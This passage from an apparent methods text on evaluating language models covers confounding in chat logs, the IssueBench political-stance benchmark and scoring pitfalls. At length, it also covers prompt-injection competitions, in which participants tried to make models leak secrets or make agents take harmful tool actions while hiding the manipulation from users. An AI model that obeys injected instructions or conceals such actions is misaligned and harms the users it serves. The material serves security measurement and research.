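Overall, long prompts do 21 points worse than short ones, but they do 5 points better on easy tasks and 10 points better on hard ones. They look worse only because people used them mostly for hard tasks. If each kind of prompt had an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, short prompts would succeed 65% of the time and long ones 72.5%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Task difficulty is a confounder because it affects both prompt length and the chance of success. The same problem would arise with politeness if people said please more often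 when asking for a cover letter than when fixing code.

Responses can also affect the prompts that follow. Suppose 100 people send a short request and 60 get a good answer. The other 40 add details and try again, and 16 succeed. In the log, short prompts succeed 60% of the time and detailed ones 40%, but the detailed prompts all come from people whose first attempt failed. If resending the short prompt would have worked for only 8 of those 40 people, adding details doubled their chance of success.

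Hicke and Tomlinson found such differences between users when they followed about 12,000 Copilot users for up to six months in 2024. People who used it on more days wrote more complex messages, brought more professional tasks and completed more of them. Practice seems to explain little of this. Future heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations, and over time an individual's messages became only 6–10% more complex, while task completion rose by at most 2%. The differences between activity groups were about ten times larger. Changes across the whole population were about three times larger than changes in individuals, mainly because new users differed from earlier ones.

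Comparing prompts from the same person removes some of this confounding. WildChat's hashed IP addresses make that roughly possible, although people share addresses and change them. It is harder with LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) lists the dataset's limited metadata as a drawback. Even the same person may write more when the task is harder, and logs don't record difficulty. Labelling tasks as easy or hard helps, but tasks with the same label still differ in difficulty. To find out what a feature causes, researchers have to set it themselves, as in experiments with randomised matched prompts, though they can still take the requests from a log.

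### IssueBench

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, turned logs into an experiment of this kind. They wanted to know which side language models take when people ask for help with writing about political issues. Most earlier studies had used multiple-choice survey questions, which few users would type. They built their prompts in five steps:

1. Collect the first message of every conversation in five logs, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. This gave 1.77 million prompts. Automatic filters removed duplicates, coding requests, other languages and very short or long messages, which left about 408,000.
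2. Have GPT-4 pick out the prompts related to politics. It chose about 32,000. On 1,000 prompts that people had also labelled, its accuracy was 94.7%.
3. Group similar prompts by computer, discard the groups that contain spam or very toxic requests, and write one issue for each suitable group. This produced 212 issues, such as the legalisation of marijuana.
4. Find the political prompts that ask for writing help, about 8,700 in all, and turn them into templates. Four graduate students replaced the issue with a gap and removed words that took a side. They left everything else alone, including the spelling, so one template begins "write me a poeem about".
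5. Insert every issue into every template in a neutral, a positive and a negative form, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad".

With 3,916 templates, this gives 3,916 × 212 × 3 = 2,490,576 prompts. Combining every template with every issue controls for the main confounder, the type of text requested. In a raw log, people who ask about immigration might mostly want angry speeches, while people who ask about recycling want school essays. IssueBench uses the same templates for both issues, so the type of text can't explain a difference in stance between them.

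#### Scoring the stance

Röttger and colleagues used a reduced set of 1,000 templates, which produced 636,000 prompts, and collected more than 25 million responses from ten models. Llama 3.1 70B then classified each response as only pro, mostly pro, neutral, mostly con, only con or a refusal.

To check Llama's labels, the lead author labelled 900 of the responses by hand. Llama reversed the direction of only 5 of the 712 responses he had labelled pro or con. It was less reliable about degree, and it put 36 of his 157 neutral responses in another class. But it also labelled 35 other responses neutral, so its neutral total of 156 nearly matched his. The labels are therefore better suited to describing how a model responds to an issue over many templates than to judging a single response.

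#### Main findings

With neutral wording, every model gave the same class of response at least half the time on at least 156 of the 212 issues. Röttger and colleagues call this issue bias, a term that also covers consistent neutrality. GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 issues, staying neutral on 69 and leaning one way on 111. Most people would want some of these leanings, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. Even if GPT-4o-mini leaned one way on all 25, it also did so on at least 86 others. These include gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which it consistently favoured and which divide American voters.

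Users could usually change a model's stance by asking. GPT-4o-mini wrote mainly positive texts on 167 issues when the prompt called the issue good, and mainly negative texts on 197 when the prompt called it bad. It often still added a point for the other side. Across the models, the more strongly a model favoured an issue by default, the harder it was to get a negative text about it.

The ten models expressed very similar mixes of stances. Röttger and colleagues compared these mixes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average divergence over all neutrally worded issues was below 0.03 for every pair of models. The models differed most clearly on Chinese politics, where Qwen and DeepSeek, both from Chinese companies, were much less critical than the others.

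For 20 issues, they also had votes from American users of iSideWith, a website where people record their political opinions. On a scale of net support from −1 to 1, the models were on average 0.27 away from Democratic voters and 0.77 away from Republican voters. This is weak evidence about American politics in general, because the website's users are volunteers and the 20 issues are just those that happened to match.

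Röttger and colleagues found that about 250 templates, with one response to each prompt, would have given nearly the same results for each issue at about a twentieth of the cost. More templates would still help anyone studying how the kind of text affects the stance.

#### How realistic are the prompts?

IssueBench takes its wording from real users, but often combines templates and issues that users didn't put together. For example, it pairs a template asking for a very bad and chaotic rap with both cryptocurrency and the Holocaust. It also counts each distinct template once, however many people typed it. Its averages therefore don't estimate what a typical user sees, or show whether a model's stance shifts during a conversation, since the method takes only first messages.

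In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) argues that templates also make prompts sound artificial. Three people ranked sets of three prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Each set had one prompt from a log, one templated prompt and one that Claude Opus 4.8 had written using real prompts as examples. The average ranks were 1.25 for real prompts, 1.26 for Claude's and 1.53 for templated ones, where lower is more realistic. The people often disagreed, but three language models picked out the templated prompts more sharply and consistently. This matters if models behave differently when they recognise a test, but Chalkidis did not examine whether they do.

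Chalkidis then measured the stance of two models with both kinds of artificial prompt and got systematically different results. The difference was clearest with neutral wording, where templated prompts made the models appear to lean further towards whatever the inserted text suggested. There were too few real prompts to tell which estimate is closer to what users get. Chalkidis found only nine that asked for writing help on immigration, and four of any kind on the conflict between Iran and the US and Israel. The study covered only six topics, but it suggests that even prompts built from logs can introduce bias.

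Other researchers have kept the method but changed the issues or the language. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) combined 107 issues from the Swedish election with 77 translated templates and three framings, for 24,717 prompts per model. The templates were chosen for their relevance to politics and don't reflect how often Swedish voters make each request. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese on 60 issues. On Chinese issues, especially sovereignty and human rights, the prompt's language had a larger effect than the country where the model was built. The country better predicted the model's stance on American governance and foreign policy.

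### Volunteers, duplicates, privacy and missing answers

All the public logs, and the competitions in which participants try to manipulate a model, depend on people who chose to take part. Participants can sometimes also choose which conversations to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts that users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI selected and donated. Only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The paper also uses transcripts from a separate study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot every week for four weeks. These transcripts give researchers whole conversation histories, but the participants were using a chatbot because a study asked them to.

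Reweighting can correct part of the imbalance. If coding makes up 40% of a log but 10% of real use, each coding request can be given a quarter of its original weight, and every other request one and a half times its original weight. This corrects the mix of tasks, but the coding requests still come from hobbyists, who write differently from ordinary programmers. A company that randomly samples requests to its own product avoids the problem for that product, but not for other companies' products.

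Duplicates also distort logs. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical LMSYS prompts that scripts had probably submitted, and Röttger and colleagues removed 4,915 prompts that mentioned hydrometry. WildChat-4.8M has huge bursts of automated translation and similar jobs in its later months. To avoid most of them, Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024, which also excluded the newest data. Removing near-duplicates is less drastic, and it cut the IssueBench templates from 3,916 to 2,475. But a request that a thousand people typed independently can look just like a thousand copies from one script. Near-duplicate filters may also delete prompts that differ only by a typo or a comma, which studies of prompt sensitivity need. Keeping a count of the copies preserves some of the information that filtering removes.

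Protecting users' privacy also limits research. Software that removes names can miss some, and it changes the prompts it edits. Röttger and colleagues dropped LMSYS prompts with blanked-out names for this or a similar reason. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that others could link a WildChat user's conversations through the coded address and browser details. Chatterji and colleagues gave users stronger protection by having software remove personal details and language models classify the messages, so that no researcher read them. Such a study can measure how common each kind of request is, but it gives other researchers no prompts to run on a new model.

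Most real requests have no answer key. IssueBench measures stance, which doesn't require a correct answer. Other studies ask a model or a person whether the response did what the user wanted, which can be hard to judge. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people label whether conversations had completed the user's task, and the two labellers agreed on only 62% of a test sample. GPT-4o-mini matched one of them on 52% and the other on 39%. The sample contained an unusually large share of difficult labels, and Hicke and Tomlinson estimate agreement of 72% and 81% over ordinary conversations. Many of the WildChat tasks labelled incomplete were not failures, because the user had only said something like "Hi".

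Researchers can instead select conversations that are easier to assess. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew 100,000 English WildChat conversations for annotation after excluding immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, so its failure rates don't cover the excluded conversations. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo score prompts by how well they would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. In users' votes, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on 52% of the 50 top-scoring prompts they sampled and 22% of the 50 lowest-scoring ones. The top-scoring prompts separate strong models from weaker ones more clearly, but they don't show how either performs on the vague and trivial requests people also send.

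## Collecting manipulation attempts through public competitions

Few people who use a chatbot try to manipulate it, so conversation logs contain few good attempts. Persuasion experiments test only the appeals that researchers chose in advance. Public competitions offer prizes to the people who are most successful at finding prompts that work. The organisers set a goal, such as making a model reveal a secret, and software checks whether each attempt reached it. Participants see the result, change their prompt and try again.

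Most of these competitions study prompt injection, text meant to replace the instructions a model was given. A user may type it, or someone may place it in material the model reads. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. Competitions count attempts differently, which can change the rate tenfold.

The main reason to hold a competition is that participants adapt. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt. A model that resists a fixed list of old attacks may still fail against someone who has studied the model. But adaptation makes the data harder to analyse. Each attempt depends on what the participant saw before, so the attempts are not a random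 sample from any population of prompts.

### From HackAPrompt to LLMail-Inject

The HackAPrompt competition drew over 2,800 participants from more than 50 countries in 2023 and collected over 600,000 prompts. In each of its ten challenges, a model had an ordinary task such as translation, and the participant had to make it print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) explains that a program could check whether an attempt had succeeded, and that nobody had to produce harmful text to succeed. Participants solved nine of the challenges within a few days but never solved the tenth.

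The scoring rules strongly affected which models participants targeted. A success against ChatGPT counted double, and the best entry using FlanT5-XXL, an open model, won a separate $2,000 prize. On the practice page, ChatGPT received 276,506 prompts and FlanT5-XXL received 227,801. GPT-3 received only 55,854, although it was the default and the organisers had expected most people to use it. Attack success rates were similar across the three models, between 7% and 9%, although ChatGPT had been the hardest target in tests before the competition. These rates don't show that the models were equally robust, because participants chose which challenges to try on each model and when to give up.

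In the SaTML contest, held at a 2024 conference on secure machine learning, participants also wrote the defences. Each defence used extra instructions and filters to protect a secret in the system prompt. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) report in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* that 39 teams submitted 72 defences, and 44 passed a test of whether the model was still useful for ordinary requests. Without that test, a team could have won by making its model refuse everything. Teams then attacked each other's defences, first in unlimited practice and later in a scored round with limited interactions.

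The attack phase produced 137,063 conversations, some with several messages, and 5,461 of them ended with a correct guess of the secret. Every defence failed at least once. A few conversations are mislabelled because a team could piece a secret together over several conversations and get credit only for the last, or find it in one and submit it from another. Debenedetti and colleagues checked a sample and found both cases rare.

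LLMail-Inject tested indirect prompt injection, in which the manipulation comes from outside the user's message. Participants wrote emails for a simulated assistant to find while it summarised an inbox or answered a question for somebody else. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the defences and make the assistant send a message with exactly the required contents. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which stages their email had passed, but could not see the model's response.

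In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran the contest in two phases. After the first, which lasted eight weeks, they strengthened the defences and added a filter that blocked earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them. Over both phases, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 unique prompts. About 29,000 of the unique prompts (about 14%) made the model call the email tool, but only about 3,000 (about 1.4%) also got past the rest of the system's defences.

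All three teams released their data, and the SaTML and LLMail-Inject organisers also released their platforms. *SoK* (2026) merges twenty public sets of injection prompts, some from competitions, into one searchable collection, but recommends using the original datasets for evaluations.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security company Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. The targets were agents, models that act through software tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios: 18 with tools such as email or home controls, 15 in software repositories, and 8 with a graphical interface. Each scenario had a harmless task from a user, a place where the participant's text would appear, and a harmful action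 that the participant tried to make the agent take. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and tested 13 models.

In most scenarios, an attempt had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model judge then scored the agent's final response from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. One criterion was always whether the response hid the manipulation from the user, and every score had to exceed 7. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the model judge.

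After the organisers removed exact duplicates, 271,588 attempts, 67,634 judged submissions and 8,648 successes remained. All 13 models failed at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from an initial trial wave.

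The models look further apart when the manipulation has to be hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the model judge. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24% of such cases passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times Claude's if a success has to be hidden, but only about 8 times if any harmful action counts. Someone worried about deleted files may prefer the second comparison, since the files are lost even if the agent reports deleting them.

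The conditions also differed between models. Dziemian and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning for ten of the models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Three models could not process images, so they were not tested on the graphical scenarios, where Gemini had its highest rate, 16.2%. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have come last, but by a smaller margin. The competition included GPT-5.1 only in the final wave.

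Several companies with models in the contest also helped design it. Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models had the lowest attack success rates. Meta helped develop the scenarios, yet its entry, a model trained specifically to resist injection, was among the more vulnerable. There is no sign that the scenarios favoured any company, but independent replication would be useful.

This contest is harder to replicate than the earlier ones. Dziemian and colleagues published the testing software and 95 successful attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. They gave each participating developer the data on its own models and on the open ones, and only the UK and US institutes received everything. None of the 95 public attacks worked on any of the closed models, so every closed model in the Arena would get a perfect score on a benchmark made from them.

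### Successes divided by what?

An attempt in the Arena was one interaction with one model. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of attempts. The published rates count the other 203,954 as failures, although some might have passed. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those that looked good enough to submit.

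The earlier contests allow similar calculations:

| Contest | What is counted | Number | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | Prompts on the practice page | 560,161 | 7.7% |
| HackAPrompt | Prompts entered for the leaderboard | 41,596 | 83.2% |
| SaTML | Conversations | 137,063 | 4.0% |
| SaTML | Pairs of an attacking team and a defence | 1,186 | 51% |
| Arena | Attempts | 271,588 | 3.2% |
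| Arena | Judged submissions | 67,634 | 12.8% |

The two SaTML rates come from the same conversations. A team that took on a particular defence succeeded 51% of the time, but usually only after many failures. A defence's designer would probably care more about this rate, because a determined team will keep trying after a failed conversation.

The success rates reported from Gray Swan's previous large contest are easy to confuse. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models, a rate of 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a success rate near 100% on a benchmark built from the same data. A summary of Zou's talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives both a 100% success rate and one violation in every 25 conversations. Presumably the higher figure measures whether any of several selected attacks worked, and the lower one measures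 how often a single conversation led to a violation.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. They discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways of attacking the same model. The first rate was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to an older Llama model, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best attack method on the same model, so much of that method's apparent power may have come from the number of tries.

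Published figures for a single model can therefore look contradictory. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of Arena attempts, but it failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). For a different Gray Swan benchmark made of strong attacks, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for up to 15. Claude Opus 5's 2.0% should be compared with the 20.0%, because it is also for up to 15 attempts.

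These contests also usually have no control condition. *CT0 (2026)* reused the Arena's program for checking tool calls and replaced some attacks with neutral text. In one scenario, both models tested still took the action that the program counted as a successful attack. An agent may do something that looks harmful simply because the task invites it. Running every scenario with neutral text, like the control prompt in a matched pair, would show how many successes the attacks caused.

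### Replaying past successes

In a competition, each model faces different prompts because participants write them while testing that model. A replay removes this difference by running one set of prompts on every model. Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on the 13 models and two others.

| Model | Share of attempts successful in the contest | Share of replayed attacks successful |
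|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | below 8.5% | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | below 8.5% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The replay rates are much higher because every attack in the set had already worked once. Qwen3 VL 235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most vulnerable model, while Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most robust.

Replay rates depend on which successful attacks go into the set. This set included 344 attacks that had worked on Gemini but only 44 from Claude Opus 4.5, because so few had worked on it. Those 44 succeeded on the other models 44–81% of the time, while none of the 276 that had worked on Qwen succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Including more attacks from the robust models would have raised almost every rate. Each model was also tested again on attacks that had already worked on it. At least half of the 44 attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5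 a second time, so they account for about a third or more of the successful replays against it. Without those 44, the replay success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 would be at most about 1.7%.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that beat robust models transfer widely because they exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The data would look much the same if attacks simply differed in strength and models in resistance. An attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model would then usually beat the others, and an attack that barely beat the least resistant model would fail on the rest. To support their explanation, they would need to show that attacks of equal overall strength succeed on different groups of models.

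Many attacks failed when repeated on the same model. Participants normally tried each text once per model, so selecting the successful attempts tended to favour lucky ones. Schulhoff and colleagues had already found at least 6,000 HackAPrompt prompts that worked only some of the time. Running each attack several times would separate reliable attacks from lucky ones, but Dziemian and colleagues considered that impractical for a contest of this size.

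Replays on newer models can instead understate their vulnerability, because nobody adapted the attacks to those models. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, failed on 16% of the replayed attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may be more robust, but participants also never had a chance to search for its weaknesses. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed LLMail-Inject attacks, GPT-4o failed on 58% and GPT-5 mini on 47%. High rates like these show that old attacks still work, but a low rate would be weaker evidence that a model is safe.

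### Uneven effort and repeated attempts

The 50 most active participants in the Arena produced about 88% of its attempts, and about the same share of its successes. If skilled people spend more time on one model than on another, the rates will differ even when the models are equally robust. In this invented example, experts succeed in 10% of attempts and beginners in 1%, whichever model they attack:

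| | Expert attempts | Beginner attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 900 | 19 | 1.9% |
| Model B | 900 | 100 | 91 | 9.1% |

To counter this, Dziemian and colleagues gave the models random names, different for each participant, and sorted the list by those names, so the default choice was effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher rates. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, and the ranking of the models changed little.

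Random names prevent people from favouring a company, but participants could still notice which model was easy to manipulate and return to it. Counting attackers doesn't show how long each one persisted or how skilled they were, and in the invented example the same people could have attacked both models. The order would also be stable if the experts had the same preferences all along. The replay is better evidence because it tests every model on the same attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best by a wide margin in both comparisons, so uneven effort is unlikely to explain its low rate. The order of models with similar rates is much less certain.

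#### Near-duplicates

The Arena's organisers removed only exact duplicates submitted for the same model and scenario, so texts that differed by a single character stayed in. A text that somebody tried on all 13 models also counts 13 times. Among the successes, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 almost identical texts, all from one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The success counts of two models began rising sharply when participants discovered widely reusable attacks. Without the participant who submitted the 63 texts, several of the published rates might have been lower.

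The SaTML data contain even more repetition. Only 30% of the opening messages were distinct, and keeping one conversation for each distinct first 20 characters would leave 4.6% of the conversations. Of the 1,548 distinct messages that opened a successful conversation, 1,338 also opened an unsuccessful one. A prompt in these data therefore rarely determines the result by itself, which also depends on the defence, the later messages and chance.

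LLMail-Inject's block list reduced copying by making participants find new attacks in the second phase. When Abdelnabi and colleagues grouped the unique prompts by wording, one method left 92,615 of them, about 45%, outside any group. A block list produces a wider variety of prompts, but it also changes what the competition measures, from how often people succeed to how often they succeed without reusing what worked before.

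#### Confidence intervals

Dziemian and colleagues report success rates of 4.82% for the tool scenarios (95% confidence interval 4.68–4.96%), 2.51% for coding (2.41–2.62%) and 3.13% for graphical interfaces (2.96–3.31%). If these intervals come from the standard formula for independent attempts, their widths imply about 213,000 attempts in total, including about 90,000 in the tool scenarios. The stated total is 271,588, which probably includes the trial wave. If so, the overall rate of 3.2% includes it too, and the rate for the 37 final scenarios would be about 3.6%.

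Whichever total is right, the intervals make little or no allowance for the similarity between attempts by the same person. Suppose the 50 most active participants made 88% of the 90,000 tool attempts in equal shares, or about 1,600 each, and that differences between participants account for just 1% of the variance. The design effect described earlier is then about 15, and the interval for tool scenarios widens to roughly 4.3–5.4%. Their rate would still be higher than that of coding scenarios. To generalise to other tools and tasks, researchers would have to allow for the choice of scenarios as well as participants, and no category had more than 18 scenarios.

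A small paid panel gives better information about how much effort attacks take. For *Render Before Reading (2026)*, seven experts worked for 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000, and wrote 2,894 attacks. Of these, 386 (13%) worked on at least one model, a rate of 2.7 successes per hour. Successes per hour is useful for comparing defences because it doesn't change when people send more careless attempts. But seven experts will think of fewer approaches than hundreds of competitors.

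### Why the rates are not attack frequencies

A rate of 0.5% does not mean that one in 200 emails will take over an agent. The number of successful attacks in ordinary use depends on three quantities:

Successful attacks = inputs read × share of inputs containing an attack × chance that such an attack works

Suppose an agent reads a million emails a year and 5% of real attacks work. If one email in 100,000 contains an attack, we would expect one successful attack every two years. If one in 1,000 does, we would expect 50 a year. Every attempt in the Arena was an attack, so we cannot use the contest to estimate what share of an agent's emails contain attacks.

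It doesn't measure the third one well either. Participants could read the conversation before their text and knew exactly which action to aim for, which an outsider usually would not. Developers who run filters alongside their models also switched them off at the organisers' request. For reasons like these, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn, and warn against reading the rates as measures of security in deployment.

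However, the 0.5% should not be treated as an upper bound, because most of the attempts behind it were experiments that a serious attacker would discard. Such an attacker could practise on a private copy of the agent and send only the attempts that had worked, which might bring the success rate closer to a replay rate. Other attackers may also be better than the participants. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, in tests that used an internal copy of the Arena.

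Even if every attack in a competition fails, the result doesn't establish how often attacks would succeed in deployment. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to make an email agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. If those attempts were independent draws from the attacks the agent will face, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 2,000 would succeed. But the attempts came from whoever chose to take part, and a later attacker may know something they did not. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

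The results also become outdated quickly. *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* lists further rounds of the Arena through August 2026 and a follow-up contest with prizes for attacks on complete commercial agents. Repeated rounds keep the attacks current, but the scenarios, models and participants change each time. So, as with the two persuasion studies, a lower rate in a later round would not by itself show that models have become harder to manipulate.

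## Scoring the responses

A study with thousands or millions of runs needs a rule that turns each response into a score, because nobody can read more than a fraction of them. Every scoring method makes mistakes. Mistakes that are equally common under all prompt variants mostly shrink the differences between scores, but if they are more common under one variant than another, they look just like an effect of the prompt.

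### Five methods and how they fail

Exact matching compares the response, or a part of it that a program extracts, with the answer key. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses templates with different answer formats. One requires the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", another requires "The answer is [choice]", and others number the options from 1 to 4. The correct option in the earlier photosynthesis question was B, carbon dioxide. A program that searches for "The answer is B" would mark "I have chosen option B" wrong, although the model followed the prompt. The model would then score lower under the first template than under the second, even if it chose B both times.

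Probability ranking compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and ignores the written response. Suppose the model is about to write "I have chosen option B". The next token is "I", perhaps with a probability of 0.99, and the four letters share part of the remaining 0.01. A may be the most probable of the four just because many English sentences begin with the word "A", so the software records A even though the model was choosing B. If the template ends with "Final answer:", the model is more likely to give the letter at once, and the method works.

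Similarity measures give partial credit to free-text answers. Word-level F1 combines the share of the response's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. Hua and colleagues note that "Fifty years" scores only 0.5 against the reference "50 years". The wrong answer "60 years" also scores 0.5, and so does the correct sentence "He stayed there for 50 years". Templates that ask for a short phrase therefore tend to score higher than those that allow a full sentence.

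Comparing the texts with an embedding model should help match "fifty" with "50". But it can give a high score to a wrong answer like "Plants take in oxygen for photosynthesis", which shares its topic and nearly all its words with the correct answer. Prompts that ask for full sentences make this error more likely, since right and wrong answers then both repeat the question.

A model judge can handle most of these cases, but it can misclassify responses in other ways. For example, if a model is asked how to make a controlled drug and describes the drug's history and chemistry at length before declining, the judge may count the response as compliance. A prompt in which a famous chemist asks would probably produce more such responses than one in which a stranger asks, so the judge would make more mistakes with the chemist prompt.

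Human raters usually provide the standard for the other methods, but they get tired and read quickly. Three students each rated 3,600 answers for Hua and colleagues in about six hours, or one every six seconds. At that speed, a rater could easily miss that a response which opens with "The answer is B" switches to A after two paragraphs of reasoning. Prompts that ask for reasoning give raters more chances to make this mistake.

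### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies comes from the scoring. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters and three small commercial ones on six benchmarks, with twelve templates for each. They first scored the multiple-choice benchmarks by comparing option probabilities, NarrativeQA (questions about stories) by word overlap, and MATH with a program that simplifies and compares formulas. They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash each question, the correct answer and the response, and had it judge all the answers.

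On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when scored by comparing option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The lowest score is no better than guessing, so under some templates the probabilities of the letters apparently did not reflect the model's answer. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.005, and the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

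(Hua and colleagues also print a range of 0.17 for Gemma-2's accuracy with the judge. Twelve values with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so the two figures can't both be right. A table elsewhere in the paper repeats the standard deviation, and a range of 0.017 would fit it.)

This is strong evidence that a poor scoring method can create most of the apparent sensitivity. Option probabilities aren't always the poor method, though, because a method can work well with one set of templates and fail with another. Seleznyov and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B's accuracy varied far more with exact matching of written answers than with option probabilities. Their prompts contained two solved examples, which presumably led the model to begin with the answer itself. Hua and colleagues gave no examples with their multiple-choice questions, and several of their templates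 asked for a sentence.

Stable scoring does not always require a model judge. On MATH, the scoring program produced almost the same agreement between templates as the judge did, because it recognised different ways of writing the same formula.

#### Answers that flip

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact rather than an inherent flaw of the models. Their results support this for average accuracy, but less so for rankings and individual questions. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers give the average rank correlation between templates under each method, using the same models. The last column gives the share of questions that one model answered correctly under all twelve templates or incorrectly under all twelve, as judged by human raters on 50 questions per benchmark.

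| Benchmark | Rule-based scoring | Model judge | Same correctness under all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

On GPQA Diamond, the four open models still changed rank often when a judge scored them. Hua and colleagues give more prominence to a correlation of 0.90, but that includes the three commercial models. If those models are clearly stronger, they will rank at the top under every template, which raises the correlation without making the order of the other four more stable.

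The human ratings also show that average accuracy can stay stable while many individual answers change. On GPQA Diamond, 24 of the 50 questions got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. If the same share of all 198 questions, about 95, changed at random, and each was right under half the templates, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates would be only about 2.5 points, because gains and losses mostly cancel. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions where 14% change, as on ARC-Challenge, it would be 0.6 points, close to the 0.5 points that Hua and colleagues found for Gemma-2, the model whose answers the raters checked.

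Some of these changes may be rating errors. If the final human label were wrong for 1% of answers, about 11% of stable questions would seem to change at least once in twelve ratings. Errors at that rate could explain most of the 14% for ARC-Challenge but not most of the 48% for GPQA Diamond. On MATH, each template also came with different solved examples, which may have caused some of the changes. The remaining changes still matter to anyone who asks a hard question only once.

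#### Changing the judge

Hua and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, by also scoring the ARC-Challenge responses with GPT-4o-mini. For six of the seven models, the two judges gave nearly the same mean and standard deviation. The seventh model was Gemini itself, whose standard deviation was 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 0.020 when it judged its own answers. The responses were the same, so the choice of judge alone made Gemini look four times as sensitive to the prompt. If Gemini rejected about 7 percentage points more of the answers than GPT-4o-mini did on a single template, that would explain most of the difference. Hua and colleagues describe the judges as consistent, which is fair for average accuracy but not for this measure of sensitivity.

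The models are from 2025 or earlier, and later evidence such as Brittlebench suggests that sensitivity to wording remains in newer ones.

### Judges are sensitive to wording too

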